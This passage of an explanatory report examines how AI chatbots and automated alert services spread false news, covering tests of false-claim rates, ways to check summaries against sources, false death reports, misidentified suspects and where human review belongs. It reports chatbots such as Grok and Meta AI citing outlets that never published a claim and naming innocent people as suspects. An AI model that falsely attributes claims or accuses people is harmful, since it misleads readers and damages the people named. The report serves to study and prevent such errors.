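| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots, ten false claims | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions based on propaganda | 12 of 180 answers, about 7%, failed to challenge the claim |

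NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) emphasised that the August 2025 figure was nearly double the 18 percent of a year earlier. However, The Decoder pointed out that over the same year, as the chatbots gained the ability to search the web, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. In 2024 they answered only 69 percent of the questions, and about 26 percent of those answers were false. If the questions they declined were no harder than the rest, answering every question accounts for about half of the rise. The share of correct rebuttals also rose, from 51 to 65 percent.

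The January 2026 figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In May 2026, NewsGuard repeated the test with ten false claims and the same 11 products, including ChatGPT-5.2.

The newest test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), also had the most favourable results. It used questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Abu-Fadel reported that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results did worse. In 18 of 120 searches, the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

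AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google showed summaries for nearly every question, and most were right, while Bing showed them for fewer than half, and most of those failed. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the summaries counted as failures still gave useful context.

The table's drop from 35 percent to 7 can't be read as a steady improvement, because NPR's questions differed from NewsGuard's usual prompts. Many of the stories had also been circulating for weeks or months, long enough for fact-checkers to respond. An alert service needs to know how a model performs ten minutes after a claim appears. The service could test this by asking the same questions after ten minutes, an hour and a day, and grading each answer by what was known at the time.

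A February 2026 study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that AI-driven information threats had accompanied at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The institute collected cases and did not measure an error rate. In one case, Grok said a real police video of a protest was fake, and the claim drew two million views. In another, it said a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting was authentic, as The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reported.

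### Keeping the text faithful to its source

The safest way to write an alert about a published story is to copy the publisher's headline. The BBC had already written its alerts for phones, so Apple could have shown them unchanged. Copying cannot turn an arrest warrant into an arrest, although it will repeat any mistake in the original. The software also has to show the whole headline, because shortening alone can create a false alert, as when "Governor resigns from hospital board" is cut to "Governor resigns". Copying does not work for police radio or sensor data, which have no headline.

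Templates suit structured data. A programmer writes a sentence with gaps, such as "An earthquake of magnitude __ struck near __ at __", and the software fills them from the agency's notice. The software cannot add a death toll because the sentence has no place for one. It can still insert a wrong value, as the *Los Angeles Times*' Quakebot did with a date, or leave a gap unfilled. In a high school soccer report quoted by New Jersey 101.5, an AI service used by an Ohio newspaper left in the placeholder for the winning team's mascot. A program can easily detect an unfilled gap and hold the story. Templates are less useful for general news, because nobody can write one in advance for every kind of event.

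#### Checking each claim

When a model writes the text, another program can compare the draft with its source before publication. The simplest check rejects any draft containing a name or number that is not in the source. This takes milliseconds and catches invented casualty figures. It would have caught the Nadal error if the program searched only the alert about Reis da Silva and that alert did not mention Nadal. If the program searched all the waiting alerts together, a separate alert about Nadal would have let the draft pass.

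A program that only checks whether a draft's words appear in the source can miss a false headline such as "Netanyahu arrested", because "Netanyahu" and "arrest" both appear in a story about a warrant for his arrest. A stricter program breaks the draft into claims and records who acted, what they did, whom or what it affected, and whether it has happened, is expected or is only alleged. For the Littler alert, it would record the claim that Littler had won the championship. The person and the verb would match the source, but the event would not, because the source reported a semi-final win. The program would therefore reject the draft.

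This comparison usually needs a second language model, ideally different from the one that wrote the draft. The second model can make mistakes too. The next table gives judgements of what each method would have done.

| False alert | Every name and number in the source | Every claim in the source | Copy the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangione shot himself | Probably missed | Probably caught | Avoided |
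| Netanyahu arrested | Missed | Probably caught | Avoided |
| Littler won the championship | Missed | Probably caught | Avoided |
| Nadal came out as gay | Probably caught | Probably caught | Avoided |
| Bridgeton shooting | Probably missed | Probably missed | Repeated |
| Iran struck Tel Aviv | Missed | Missed | Repeated |

All these methods compare a text with its source, so they cannot help when the source is false, as in the last two rows. NewsBreak and X needed to verify the events before any software wrote about them.

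An imperfect check can still be useful, because the software can show the original headline in place of a rejected summary. Suppose a model writes 10,000 summaries and gets 1 percent wrong, and a check catches 90 of the 100 errors but also rejects 5 percent of the 9,900 correct summaries. After the software replaces all 585 rejected summaries, ten of the remaining 9,415 are wrong, or about one in 940. The 495 unnecessary rejections do little harm, since readers just see a longer headline, whereas an event detector that wrongly rejected 5 percent of true reports would miss real events. But at the same rates, a company that wrote 10 million summaries a day would still publish 10,000 wrong ones.

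Linking to the sources does not replace this check. Abu-Fadel reported that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about 11 percent of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Software can catch this kind of false attribution by searching the outlet's website for the story before naming the outlet.

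#### Separate items and protected words

A summariser should process each story separately and never combine two in one sentence. This keeps names in one story out of the summary of another, though it would not have prevented "Netanyahu arrested", which came from a single story. Separate summaries make the message longer, however, and Apple designed its feature to reduce interruptions. A phone can limit the length by showing the most important headline in full, followed by the number of other alerts.

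Designers can also list words and prefixes that a summary may not drop, such as "not", "denies", "alleged", "warrant", "semi-final" and "anti-". If one of these appears in the source sentence but not in the draft, the software uses the original headline. The list will never be complete, and the check will reject some summaries that express the same meaning in other words, but it takes almost no computing power.

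#### Stating what is unconfirmed

When a report is uncertain, the alert should name whoever made the claim and whoever could confirm it. "Explosion at chemical plant" could become "Residents report explosion at chemical plant; fire department has not confirmed". The longer version stays accurate if the noise turns out to be planned gas burning. The alert should also show when it was sent, because "has not confirmed" may be out of date five minutes later.

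Careful wording does not make a weak report safe to publish. Many people will remember the explosion and forget that the report came from residents, and another service may shorten the alert again. A trading program may miss the qualifier, as it could have with Tracer's SpaceX headline. The publisher should therefore put the verification status in a data field as well as in the sentence, and still apply its usual publishing threshold.

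Chatbots can also state when they cannot verify a claim. During the Iran war, a false post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's answers about the post and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. While an event is unfolding, this is better than a confident guess. A chatbot could also give the time of its newest source and decline to judge a video unless it had found the original upload.

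Declining to answer more often can mean correcting fewer false claims. The chatbots NewsGuard tested gave fewer correct rebuttals in 2024, when they refused nearly a third of the questions, than in 2025, when they refused none. A chatbot would keep most of the benefit of declining if it rejected claims that a reliable source has already contradicted and withheld a verdict only when its search found no first-hand evidence either way.

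### Labels and disclaimers

According to 90.5 The Night's *Bridgeton Police Shooting Story is Fake* (2023), the story about the invented Bridgeton killing ended with a disclaimer that AI had assisted with the content, that it might contain errors and that readers should "verify critical information with trusted sources". X's page about the supposed strike on Tel Aviv had a small-print warning that Grok could make mistakes, followed by "Verify its outputs."

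Neither case shows how the notes affected readers' beliefs, because nobody compared people who saw them with people who did not. The notes were also poorly placed, since anyone who read only the headline in a list or notification would not have seen them.

A label that appears on every item also cannot help readers tell true items from false ones. Readers can learn from Apple's footer that Apple's software wrote the summary and the BBC did not. That may lead them to trust the summary less than a BBC headline, but it gives them no reason to doubt "Netanyahu arrested" more than the accurate items beside it.

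Advising readers to verify an alert shifts the work of checking from the publisher to readers and the police. A resident who reads about a shooting nearby has few ways to check except phoning the police, and dispatchers in Greenfield, Massachusetts, have already complained about such calls. If 1,000 people receive a false alert and one in 50 phones to check, the dispatch centre gets 20 calls about an event that never happened, when the publisher could have made one call itself.

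Specific labels are more promising. The community note on the fake airport video addressed that one video, and Grok began citing the note within about a minute, though people may respond differently from a chatbot. The Turing Institute proposed a label that falls between the two kinds, a pop-up warning that a chatbot's answers are unreliable while an incident is still unfolding. It would be more informative than a permanent footer because it would appear only when errors are more likely. But the software would first have to recognise that an incident was under way, and it might fail to in the earliest minutes, when the warning is most needed.

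A publisher can test a label by showing the same false alert to two randomly chosen groups, including the label for only one, and asking both whether they think the event happened. The test should also include true alerts, because a label that makes people doubt a real fire could do more harm than the errors it warns about.

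## Reporting deaths and naming suspects

Most false alerts spread their harm across many readers, but a false death report or accusation falls on one person and the people close to them. A disclaimer does little for someone wrongly named as a murderer. A correction cannot fully undo the harm, because some readers will never see the correction and screenshots of the original may circulate for years. Publishing quickly seldom helps readers, since early news of a death has little value and people hiding from a gunman need his location rather than his name.

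In June 2026 a poster on Facebook, allegedly made with AI, falsely announced the death of the Indian actor Doddanna. He said the hoax had caused him mental anguish and brought calls from many worried people, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1550*. YourLifeChoices' *How AI-generated ‘news’ creates trauma* describes a 2024 case in which an AI-written news item reported that a woman's partner had died on the same day as her, when he was alive and mourning her.

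The main exception is a dangerous suspect who is still at large, when a name and photograph may help people stay safe. A mistake can also do the most damage in this situation. In May 2021 the crime app Citizen offered $30,000 for information about whoever started a wildfire in Los Angeles. It labelled an innocent man the arsonist on its livestream and notified more than 800,000 users, according to Law Officer. People at the company made that decision without using AI.

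### False reports of deaths

On August 12, 2026, Google's search results gave a date of death for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was alive. No major news outlet had reported his death. The date apparently came from a vandalised Wikipedia page, according to *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026). Google said that nobody at the company had entered the date and that vandalism of public sources can affect its results.

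The false edit, which said Altman had been assassinated, appeared at 9:47 a.m. Greenwich time, and an editor corrected it at 10:29. A later edit declared him dead again, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *维基百科信息遭恶意篡改，谷歌搜索误显示OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼死讯* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation said volunteers reversed the malicious edits within one to 43 minutes, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026). Wikipedia then limited editing of the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

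If Google had waited an hour before showing any new date of death and then rechecked the page, it would have found each of those false edits gone. Delaying a true date of death in a search panel by an hour does little harm. But the delay works only for pages that many volunteers watch, because a hoax on an obscure person's page can survive for months. Altman's page had 22 edits that day, compared with five earlier in the month, but a sudden burst of edits is a poor warning sign because a real death would also cause one.

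An unconfirmed report of a death is more likely to be true if the person is old. Suppose vandals falsely add a death to a famous person's page once every ten years, or on one day in 3,650. A 41-year-old man has very roughly a 1 in 150,000 chance of dying on a given day. If a true death would also reach the page that day, a new date of death on his page has only about a 2 percent chance of being correct. For a 90-year-old man, whose daily chance of dying is about 1 in 2,200, the same edit would be correct about 60 percent of the time. Neither probability is high enough to justify publishing the report. A system tested mainly on deaths of elderly people could therefore seem far more reliable than it would be for the young.

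A false report can also start as a joke. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI chatbot told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* linked the claim to a Reddit group with 45,000 subscribers that posts false stories to expose AI models that repeat them. WKNA49 News had also reported the death as real. If it took the story from the group, both reports had the same origin. A president's death is especially easy to check because every major news agency would report it within minutes, so the absence of such reports should have been enough to block the answer.

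#### Two people with one name

In July 2025 Dave Barry, an American humour columnist, searched for his name and found that Google's AI Overview listed him as dead. PPC Land reported that the software had confused him with another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester who died in 2016. The overview combined the columnist's photograph and Pulitzer Prize with a death date of November 20, 2024. That date doesn't match the activist's death either, so the software must have made at least one other mistake.

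After Barry complained, Google's overview replaced the description of his career with the activist's but still listed him as dead. Over the next few days it changed his status to alive, back to dead, and to alive again. Software that stores a separate record for each person, with a date of birth and occupation, could have rejected the activist's details at once. TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* put the question to five other AI tools, including Google's Gemini. All of them answered adequately, so the available sources were good enough to tell the two men apart.

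#### Obituaries written in advance

News organisations prepare obituaries of famous people before they die. In November 2020 Radio France Internationale, a French public broadcaster, accidentally published about 100 of these obituaries, including one for Queen Elizabeth II, while moving its website to new software. Such an obituary contains few signs of error for a news-monitoring program to detect, because it comes from a trusted newsroom, runs to hundreds of words and describes the person's life accurately.

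The publisher can store draft obituaries on a system with no connection to the live site. It can also leave the date and place of death blank and set the software to block any obituary with those fields empty. A program that reads other outlets' news can check for the same blank fields and treat dozens of reports of celebrity deaths from one outlet within an hour as a fault.

### How software names the wrong person

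In 2024 Hoodline San Jose, an AI-powered local news site, reported that the San Mateo County District Attorney faced a murder charge. The district attorney's office was in fact prosecuting somebody else. AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* attributes the story to a misread press release. "District attorney charges man with murder" and "District attorney charged with murder" use nearly the same words. A check that every name in the draft also appears in the source would have passed the story.

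Microsoft's Copilot chatbot made a similar error with a retired journalist, linking his name to crimes he had once reported on. It also gave out his address and phone number, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*. One plausible cause is that the software links names to crimes based on how often they appear together. A reporter who has covered 300 trials has a byline next to 300 crimes, while most of the defendants appear next to one, so the reporter's name would have the strongest link to crime.

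To prevent these errors, a program can label each person in the source as accused, victim, witness, police officer, lawyer, judge or reporter, and reject any draft that changes someone's role. District attorneys occasionally face charges, so the system needs an exception for a source that clearly describes one as the defendant. A person should read those stories before they go out.

#### A false name after the Southport killings

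On July 29, 2024, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Police arrested a 17-year-old but did not release his name because of his age. Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as an American news channel, published a false name and described the suspect as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He had been born in Wales. The false name spread widely on X. Police announced the next day that the name was wrong, and Channel3Now later apologised.

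Riots followed in Southport and other towns. The false name was one of several claims that stirred up anger, so it is impossible to measure how much it contributed to the riots. It is also unclear whether a person or a program wrote the Channel3Now story. But an automated system could easily have repeated the false name, because it was trending and had appeared on what looked like a news site.

The rumour supplied a name when there was no official one. On August 1, a judge allowed the press to identify the suspect, partly to counter misinformation. Until then, an accurate alert could only have reported that police had arrested a 17-year-old and had not named him. Software should treat a name that appears while the official one is withheld as less likely to be genuine, because the people who know the real name are usually not allowed to publish it.

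#### Chatbots and photographs

After the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025, users asked Grok about a rumour that named an innocent man as the suspect. Grok replied that he was the "alleged suspect", although no authority had accused him, and cited CNN, The New York Times and Fox News. NewsGuard, in an account carried by the AI Incident Database, found that none of the three had named him as the suspect.

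Grok also wrote that a photograph placed beside a profile picture appeared to show him at the scene. A resemblance between two pictures is very weak evidence that they show the same person. If a face-matching program compares a blurry photograph with 10 million profile pictures and wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, it will return about 100 wrong people, along with the right one if he is in the collection.

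Police have made similar mistakes with much worse results. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that a woman spent six months in jail after AI software linked her to a series of bank frauds. She maintains her innocence and is suing the city and a detective.

After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok gave a false name for the bystander who had disarmed one of the attackers. The name came from a new website that imitated a news outlet. In another answer, Grok identified a photograph of the bystander as one of an Israeli hostage. Social media users also circulated a picture of a Sydney man who had the same name as one of the attackers but no connection with him. A program that searched for the attacker's name and took the first profile photograph it found would make the same mistake.

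### The complaint against CrimeRadar

An alert can identify people without naming them. On May 28, 2026, CrimeRadar published an alert about an incident in Park Rapids, Minnesota, a town of about 4,000 people. The dispatch call was an "officer assist", but the alert labelled it a "sex crime", according to the man it concerned. He says he had only been shouting at a young relative to get out of the water at a park. Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps* (2026) reported that police filed no charges. In a town that size, people who had seen officers talking to him could connect him with the label.

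The man says the alert stayed online for two weeks. The app displays incidents for only two weeks, according to the Athol Daily News, so the alert may have expired rather than been removed. He demanded that the company remove it within 72 hours and complained to the consumer protection division of the state attorney general's office. A friend or relative quoted by Ground News said he had hardly left his apartment since.

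He does not appear to have filed a lawsuit, although news coverage has called this a defamation case. In June he was still struggling to find a lawyer, and *CrimeRadar Hit with Legal Threat Over False Sex Crime Label* (Wu) reports only that he plans to take legal action. No court has therefore ruled on whether the company is liable.

In an earlier Minnesota case, summarised by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, police announced that they had arrested a man over the killing of an officer, and a newspaper and a television station reported the arrest. Police later cleared him, and he sued the outlets' owner. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court held that the law protects fair and accurate reports of what police say at an official news conference or in a press release. If the issue reached a court, CrimeRadar would have difficulty relying on that protection, because a radio call is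 much less formal than a press release and, if the call was only an "officer assist", the label did not report it accurately.

The man could also have difficulty, because he would have to show that people understood the alert to be about him. ChatGPT invented a murder conviction for a private man in Norway, who filed a complaint under the accuracy rule in European data protection law instead of suing for defamation. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that defamation might be hard for him to prove.

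### How many people share a name

Suppose police in an American city with 500,000 male residents charge a 43-year-old electrician called James Smith, and a program looks for more information about him. In the 1990 census about 3.3 percent of American men were called James, and in the 2010 census about 0.83 percent of Americans had the surname Smith. If first names and surnames are independent, the city has about this many men called James Smith:

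500,000 × 0.033 × 0.0083 ≈ 137

Each further detail reduces the number. About 1.3 percent of men are 43 years old. Suppose also that the accused lives in a district with a tenth of the city's people, and that one man in 100 is an electrician. If m is the number of other men expected to match, and the program picks one match at random, the probability that it has picked the right man is:

(1 − e^(−m)) / m

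| Details that match | Other men expected to match | Probability of the right man |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 137 | Under 1% |
| Name and age | 1.8 | 47% |
| Name, age and district | 0.18 | 92% |
| Name, age, district and occupation | 0.002 | 99.9% |

Even with the name, age and district, about one identification in 12 would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for suggesting a contact to a reporter, but not for choosing a photograph of someone charged with murder.

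The last figure is also too optimistic. Details are rarely independent; a father and son, for example, may share a name, an address and a trade. Online profiles often give only a rough age. If the program accepts anyone within five years of 43, about 20 other men match on name and age, and the probability falls from 47 percent to about 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the accused lives in the city, and if he was only visiting, every match is wrong.

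Search engines create another problem because they tend to list the best-known person first, so a famous James Smith would be the most likely to be wrongly linked to the electrician's charge.

Misspellings also enlarge the group. If a program accepts three other spellings, each as common as the first, the 92 percent in the table drops to about 72. Coen (2026) reported in *Grand Forks PD accused of wrongfully arresting man because of spelling error* that a Colorado man is suing the police in Grand Forks, North Dakota, alleging that a spelling error in the investigation led to his wrongful arrest for a sex crime. The city, its police and the county prosecutors deny wrongdoing, Carmenaty (2026) reported in *Grand Forks police, prosecutors deny wrongdoing in Colorado man’s wrongful arrest lawsuit*.

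A program should therefore treat a missing detail as unknown, never as a match. If even one detail contradicts another, it should not link the two records until a person has explained the difference. In Dave Barry's case, either the occupation or the home would have been enough to prevent the link.

Even a perfect match is not evidence of guilt. ChatGPT correctly gave the Norwegian man's home town and number of sons in the same answer that contained the invented conviction. Those details could only have confirmed which man the answer was about, but readers and other software can easily take them as evidence that the rest is true.

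### A procedure for confirming names

Large news organisations have published most of the rules a system needs. The BBC's *Editorial Guidelines* tell journalists to prefer first-hand sources and to be reluctant to rely on only one. The Associated Press's *Statement of News Values and Principles* normally requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous, with a rare exception for an authoritative person with very detailed information. The *Reuters Handbook of Journalism* tells journalists to prefer named sources and requires a supervisor's approval for a story based on a single anonymous one.

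These rules leave room for judgement that software does not have. The table turns them into a stricter version for automated alerts.

| Report | Who may confirm it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a public figure | The family, the person's own office or spokesperson, a hospital, the police | A Wikipedia edit, a trending post, an AI answer |
| Death of a private person | Police or a coroner releasing the name | Online tributes, an obituary of unknown origin |
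| Name of a suspect | Police or prosecutors in an official statement, a court record | Police radio, a witness, a photograph, an unsourced report |

One of these confirmations can be enough if the program finds it on a channel already known to be genuine, such as the police department's website. If the statement appears only on a social media account, the program should look for it in a second place that the same organisation controls.

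When no direct statement is available, two news agencies can confirm a death if they attribute it to separate sources, rather than to each other or the same publicist. The rule for naming suspects should be stricter. Two agencies quoting anonymous officials should not be enough for an automated alert, because investigators are often wrong about a suspect in the first hours.

#### Next of kin

Under its guidelines, the BBC aims to keep relatives from learning of a death through the news, as far as is reasonably possible. This matters most after accidents and crimes, when the media may get a name before police have reached the family. Software cannot reliably tell whether the family knows, so it should wait for police or a coroner to release the name, which they usually do only after telling the relatives. It does not need to wait any longer if a head of state has died and their office has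 announced the death.

Leaving out a victim's name may not be enough to hide their identity, since "a 34-year-old teacher from Mill Lane" will identify them to most people on the street. But an alert that is too vague can frighten thousands of families whose relatives are safe. After a plane crash, the BBC aims to give details such as the airline, flight number and route, so that most worried people can tell that their relatives were not on board. An automated alert can give similar details about a bus or train crash while leaving out the age, home and occupation of anyone hurt.

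#### Wording and legal limits

An alert must report a suspect's exact status. Police may question people without arresting them, and many people they arrest are never charged. The *Associated Press Stylebook* advises writers to avoid phrases such as "arrested for killing", which imply guilt, and to use "arrested on a charge of killing". A program can store the status in a field with fixed values, such as "questioned", "arrested", "charged" and "convicted", and use only the verb that matches the current value.

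Even when officials have confirmed a name, publishing it may be unlawful or unfair. Courts in some countries restrict naming suspects under 18, as in the Southport case. Since 2021 the Associated Press has stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes, because it seldom follows such cases to the end, and the name stays online even if prosecutors drop the charge. An automated service is even less likely to follow up, so the same rule would suit it, and it should not name a suspect if it cannot track the outcome of the case.

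#### When confirmation does not arrive

A system can usually report an event without identifying the person involved. The headline "Police charge man with murder in San Mateo County" would have given Hoodline's readers the news without risk of accusing the wrong person. For a suspect who is still at large, the system should publish a name or photograph only from an official police notice. It should link to it and remove the name or photograph when police withdraw the notice.

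A death report has to name the person, because the person's identity is what makes the death news. The software should hold the report even if competitors have published it, check again every few minutes, and pass it to an editor. If the report is still unconfirmed after several hours, it is probably false.

Adding "reportedly" to an unconfirmed name is not an acceptable compromise, because the person's neighbours may not notice the word.

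Chatbots need a separate rule because the user may supply the name. When somebody asks whether a particular man is the killer, the chatbot can answer that police have not named a suspect, give the time of its latest official source, and leave his name out of the reply. If police have named someone else, it can say so and link to their statement. Grok's replies on X are public, so repeating the name there, even to reject the rumour, would create another page connecting an innocent person with the crime. Chatbots should also decline to identify a suspect from a photograph.

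## Placing human review where it can stop an error

Many of the checks described so far end by passing a doubtful report to an editor. The editor can stop an error only if the service puts this review before publication and allows enough time to compare the report with the evidence.

### Four arrangements

A service can require approval before every alert, or only before those that could do serious harm, such as alerts that name a suspect. It can also start a countdown of perhaps 20 seconds and send the alert unless someone stops it. Or it can publish at once and let staff edit afterwards, as Citizen did with its crime alerts.

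| Arrangement | Delay to a true alert | Can stop | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every alert | The review, plus any queue | Errors a reviewer can recognise from the material on the screen | Errors the reviewer shares with the software |
| Approval for high-harm alerts | The same, but for few alerts | Errors in reports the software classes as high-harm | Errors in reports it puts in the wrong class |
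| Countdown | The length of the countdown | Obvious errors, if someone is watching | Errors that take longer to check, and all errors when the desk is empty |
| Editing afterwards | None | Errors in later versions of the text | The first notification and anything people or programs do because of it |

Human approval before every alert offers the most protection, but errors can still get through. CNBC and Reuters both employ editors, yet they published the false report of a tariff pause in April 2025. A reviewer who relies on the same bad source as the software will approve the same mistake. Approval can also become a formality, as it might at Reuters when a journalist has about a second to compare Fact Genie's suggestion with a press release.

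Requiring approval only for high-harm alerts takes much less work, but the software has to identify those alerts from the same text that may contain the error. When CrimeRadar turned a garbled name into "shooter at Town Hall", the report did not meet the company's criteria for escalation. The criteria should therefore cover any claim of violence, death or crime, even if the rest of the report looks routine.

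With a countdown, an alert is published unless someone stops it in time, so the countdown prevents errors only if staff are there to check. If staff look at 80 percent of alerts before the countdown ends and recognise 60 percent of the false ones they look at, they will stop 48 of every 100 false alerts, compared with 60 if every alert had to wait for their review. If nobody is at the desk at night, every false alert will be published.

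Editing a story after publication suits facts that change, such as the number of people injured. But it can't recall a notification that someone has already read, and a trading program may have acted on the error within a second.

The earlier formula for waiting shows which alerts deserve a review. With c as the share of false alerts that the reviewer catches, and p, L and d as before, review pays when:

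(1 − p) × c × L > p × d

Suppose a report has a 95 percent chance of being true and a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors. If a false alert does 20 units of harm and delaying a true one does 1, review prevents 0.6 units of harm on average and causes 0.95, so the service should publish without it. If the report names a murder suspect, a false alert might do 200 units of harm and a delay almost none. Review would then prevent 6 units of harm on average and cause very little. These figures leave out reviewers' wages and any true alerts they stop by mistake.

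### The staffing sum

According to its published figures, Reuters Tracer produces 6,695 potentially newsworthy clusters of tweets a day. Reading them at one minute each would take about 112 hours, or 14 eight-hour shifts. Because tweets arrive day and night, the service would need five people on duty at all times, each busy 93 percent of the time. That would require about 21 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness.

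In a test on 400 clusters, about a third of those the software accepted were not even partly newsworthy. At that rate, reviewers would spend a combined 36 hours or so a day on items that no news service would want. A minute per item is also too short to phone a fire department, so they would mostly catch errors visible in the tweets.

The disaster feed is easier to staff. Reviewing its 101 headlines a day at five minutes each would take about 8.4 hours, or roughly one shift. But disasters happen at all hours, so someone has to be on duty around the clock, which takes a little over four full-time staff. The person on duty would spend only 35 percent of the time reviewing headlines.

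Even so, some headlines would have to wait. If headlines arrived at random, the average wait would be about 1.4 minutes, so the review would add more than six minutes in total. Liu and colleagues give three sample headlines with the times of the first Reuters alerts, which show the effect that delay would have had.

| Event in 2016 | Feed's lead over Reuters | After a review |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion at a SpaceX site | 8 minutes | 2 minutes ahead |
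| Fire at O'Hare airport, Chicago | 23 minutes | 17 minutes ahead |
| Shooting at an Istanbul nightclub | 3 minutes | 3 minutes behind |

These are only examples, and real queues would be worst during a major attack or storm, when many reports arrive together. Sorting the queue by urgency and shortening reviews of well-supported reports would help. If 80 of the 101 headlines had first-hand sources and took half a minute each, while the other 21 still took five minutes each, the day's review time would fall from 8.4 hours to 2.4.

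### Facebook's Trending topics

Reviewers can also fail because they were asked the wrong question. In August 2016 Facebook further automated Trending, its list of popular news topics, and stopped having people write the descriptions. Quartz's *After replacing human editors with an algorithm* reported that the company had laid off the whole editorial staff. Two days later, on August 28, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. The story had more than 200,000 likes, and Facebook removed it from the section the next morning.

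People were still involved after the editors had gone, so this was not simply a software failure. Facebook's announcement, *Search FYI*, explained that staff would keep confirming that each topic was tied to a current real-world event. Its example of a topic that wouldn't qualify was #lunch, which many people discuss every day but which isn't news.

A Facebook spokesperson said the Trending team had accepted the Kelly topic over the weekend because there were enough relevant articles and posts, according to Engadget's *Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics* (2016). The team removed it after a second look found the story inaccurate. The first review therefore tested whether people were discussing the story, and a popular hoax easily passes that test. If the reviewers had needed to find a statement from Fox or Kelly, they would probably have rejected the topic.

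False stories continued to appear in Facebook's trending topics. The Washington Post recorded the topics every hour between August 31 and September 22 and found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate" (Ingram, 2016, *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem*). One came from a website with "Fakingnews" in its address, which a reviewer who opened the source would almost certainly have noticed. Ingram gives neither the total number of topics nor a comparable count from before the editors were laid off, so we can't tell from these figures how many errors the editors used to prevent.

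### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, a person sent a false ballistic missile warning to phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii during a drill run by the state's emergency agency. A supervisor had phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but mistakenly included the words "this is not a drill".

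Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", according to the investigator's remarks in Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, could not interview the officer or judge whether this account was true. The day shift's supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift and was elsewhere.

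The officer chose the live missile warning from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked yes. The same prompt appeared before tests, and it did not repeat the text of the message. Someone who believes a missile is coming will click yes, so the prompt could only catch an accidental selection.

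In the testimony *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because the other officers knew they were in a drill. That is convincing for this case, but if the recording had left out the word "exercise", a second officer listening to the same speakerphone could have made the same mistake. Calling Pacific Command back on a known number would have protected against the mistake in either case, because its staff knew there was no launch.

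*All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), Hawaii's own review, found that the software had no feature for approval by two authorised people and that only some shifts required two people to send a missile alert. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, describes no such requirement on any shift before the morning of the false alert.

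A second approval would have taken little time. According to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), a real launch would leave about 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public. If another officer took 20 seconds to read the message, that would use 2 or 3 percent of the available time. The workload would also be small. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, counted just over 35,000 wireless emergency alerts in five years, of which the National Weather Service sent more than 33,000. All other US agencies together sent about one a day.

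The mistake was obvious almost at once, but the correction took 38 minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alarm |
| 8:12 | The agency stops further retransmission, which does not remove messages already on phones |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no missile |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss which type of emergency message to use for a correction |
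| 8:31 | A supervisor starts creating the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones and broadcasters through the alert system |

Hara blamed the delay mainly on the lack of a system for responding to a false alert. Staff had to work out how to send a correction while worried callers jammed their phone lines. For people who relied on the alert system, the wait was more than twice as long as the warning time for a real missile.

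Phone companies could not have caught the error either. McGinnis explained that neither alert system lets them question a message, so the agency was the last place where a person could stop the error.

Hawaii's agency now requires two people to validate both tests and live alerts. The recording also shows that "This is not a drill" can be said during a drill. Software that listens to emergency radio should therefore hold the alert and play the audio to a person when it finds both that phrase and "exercise" in the same traffic.

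### How well people catch machine errors

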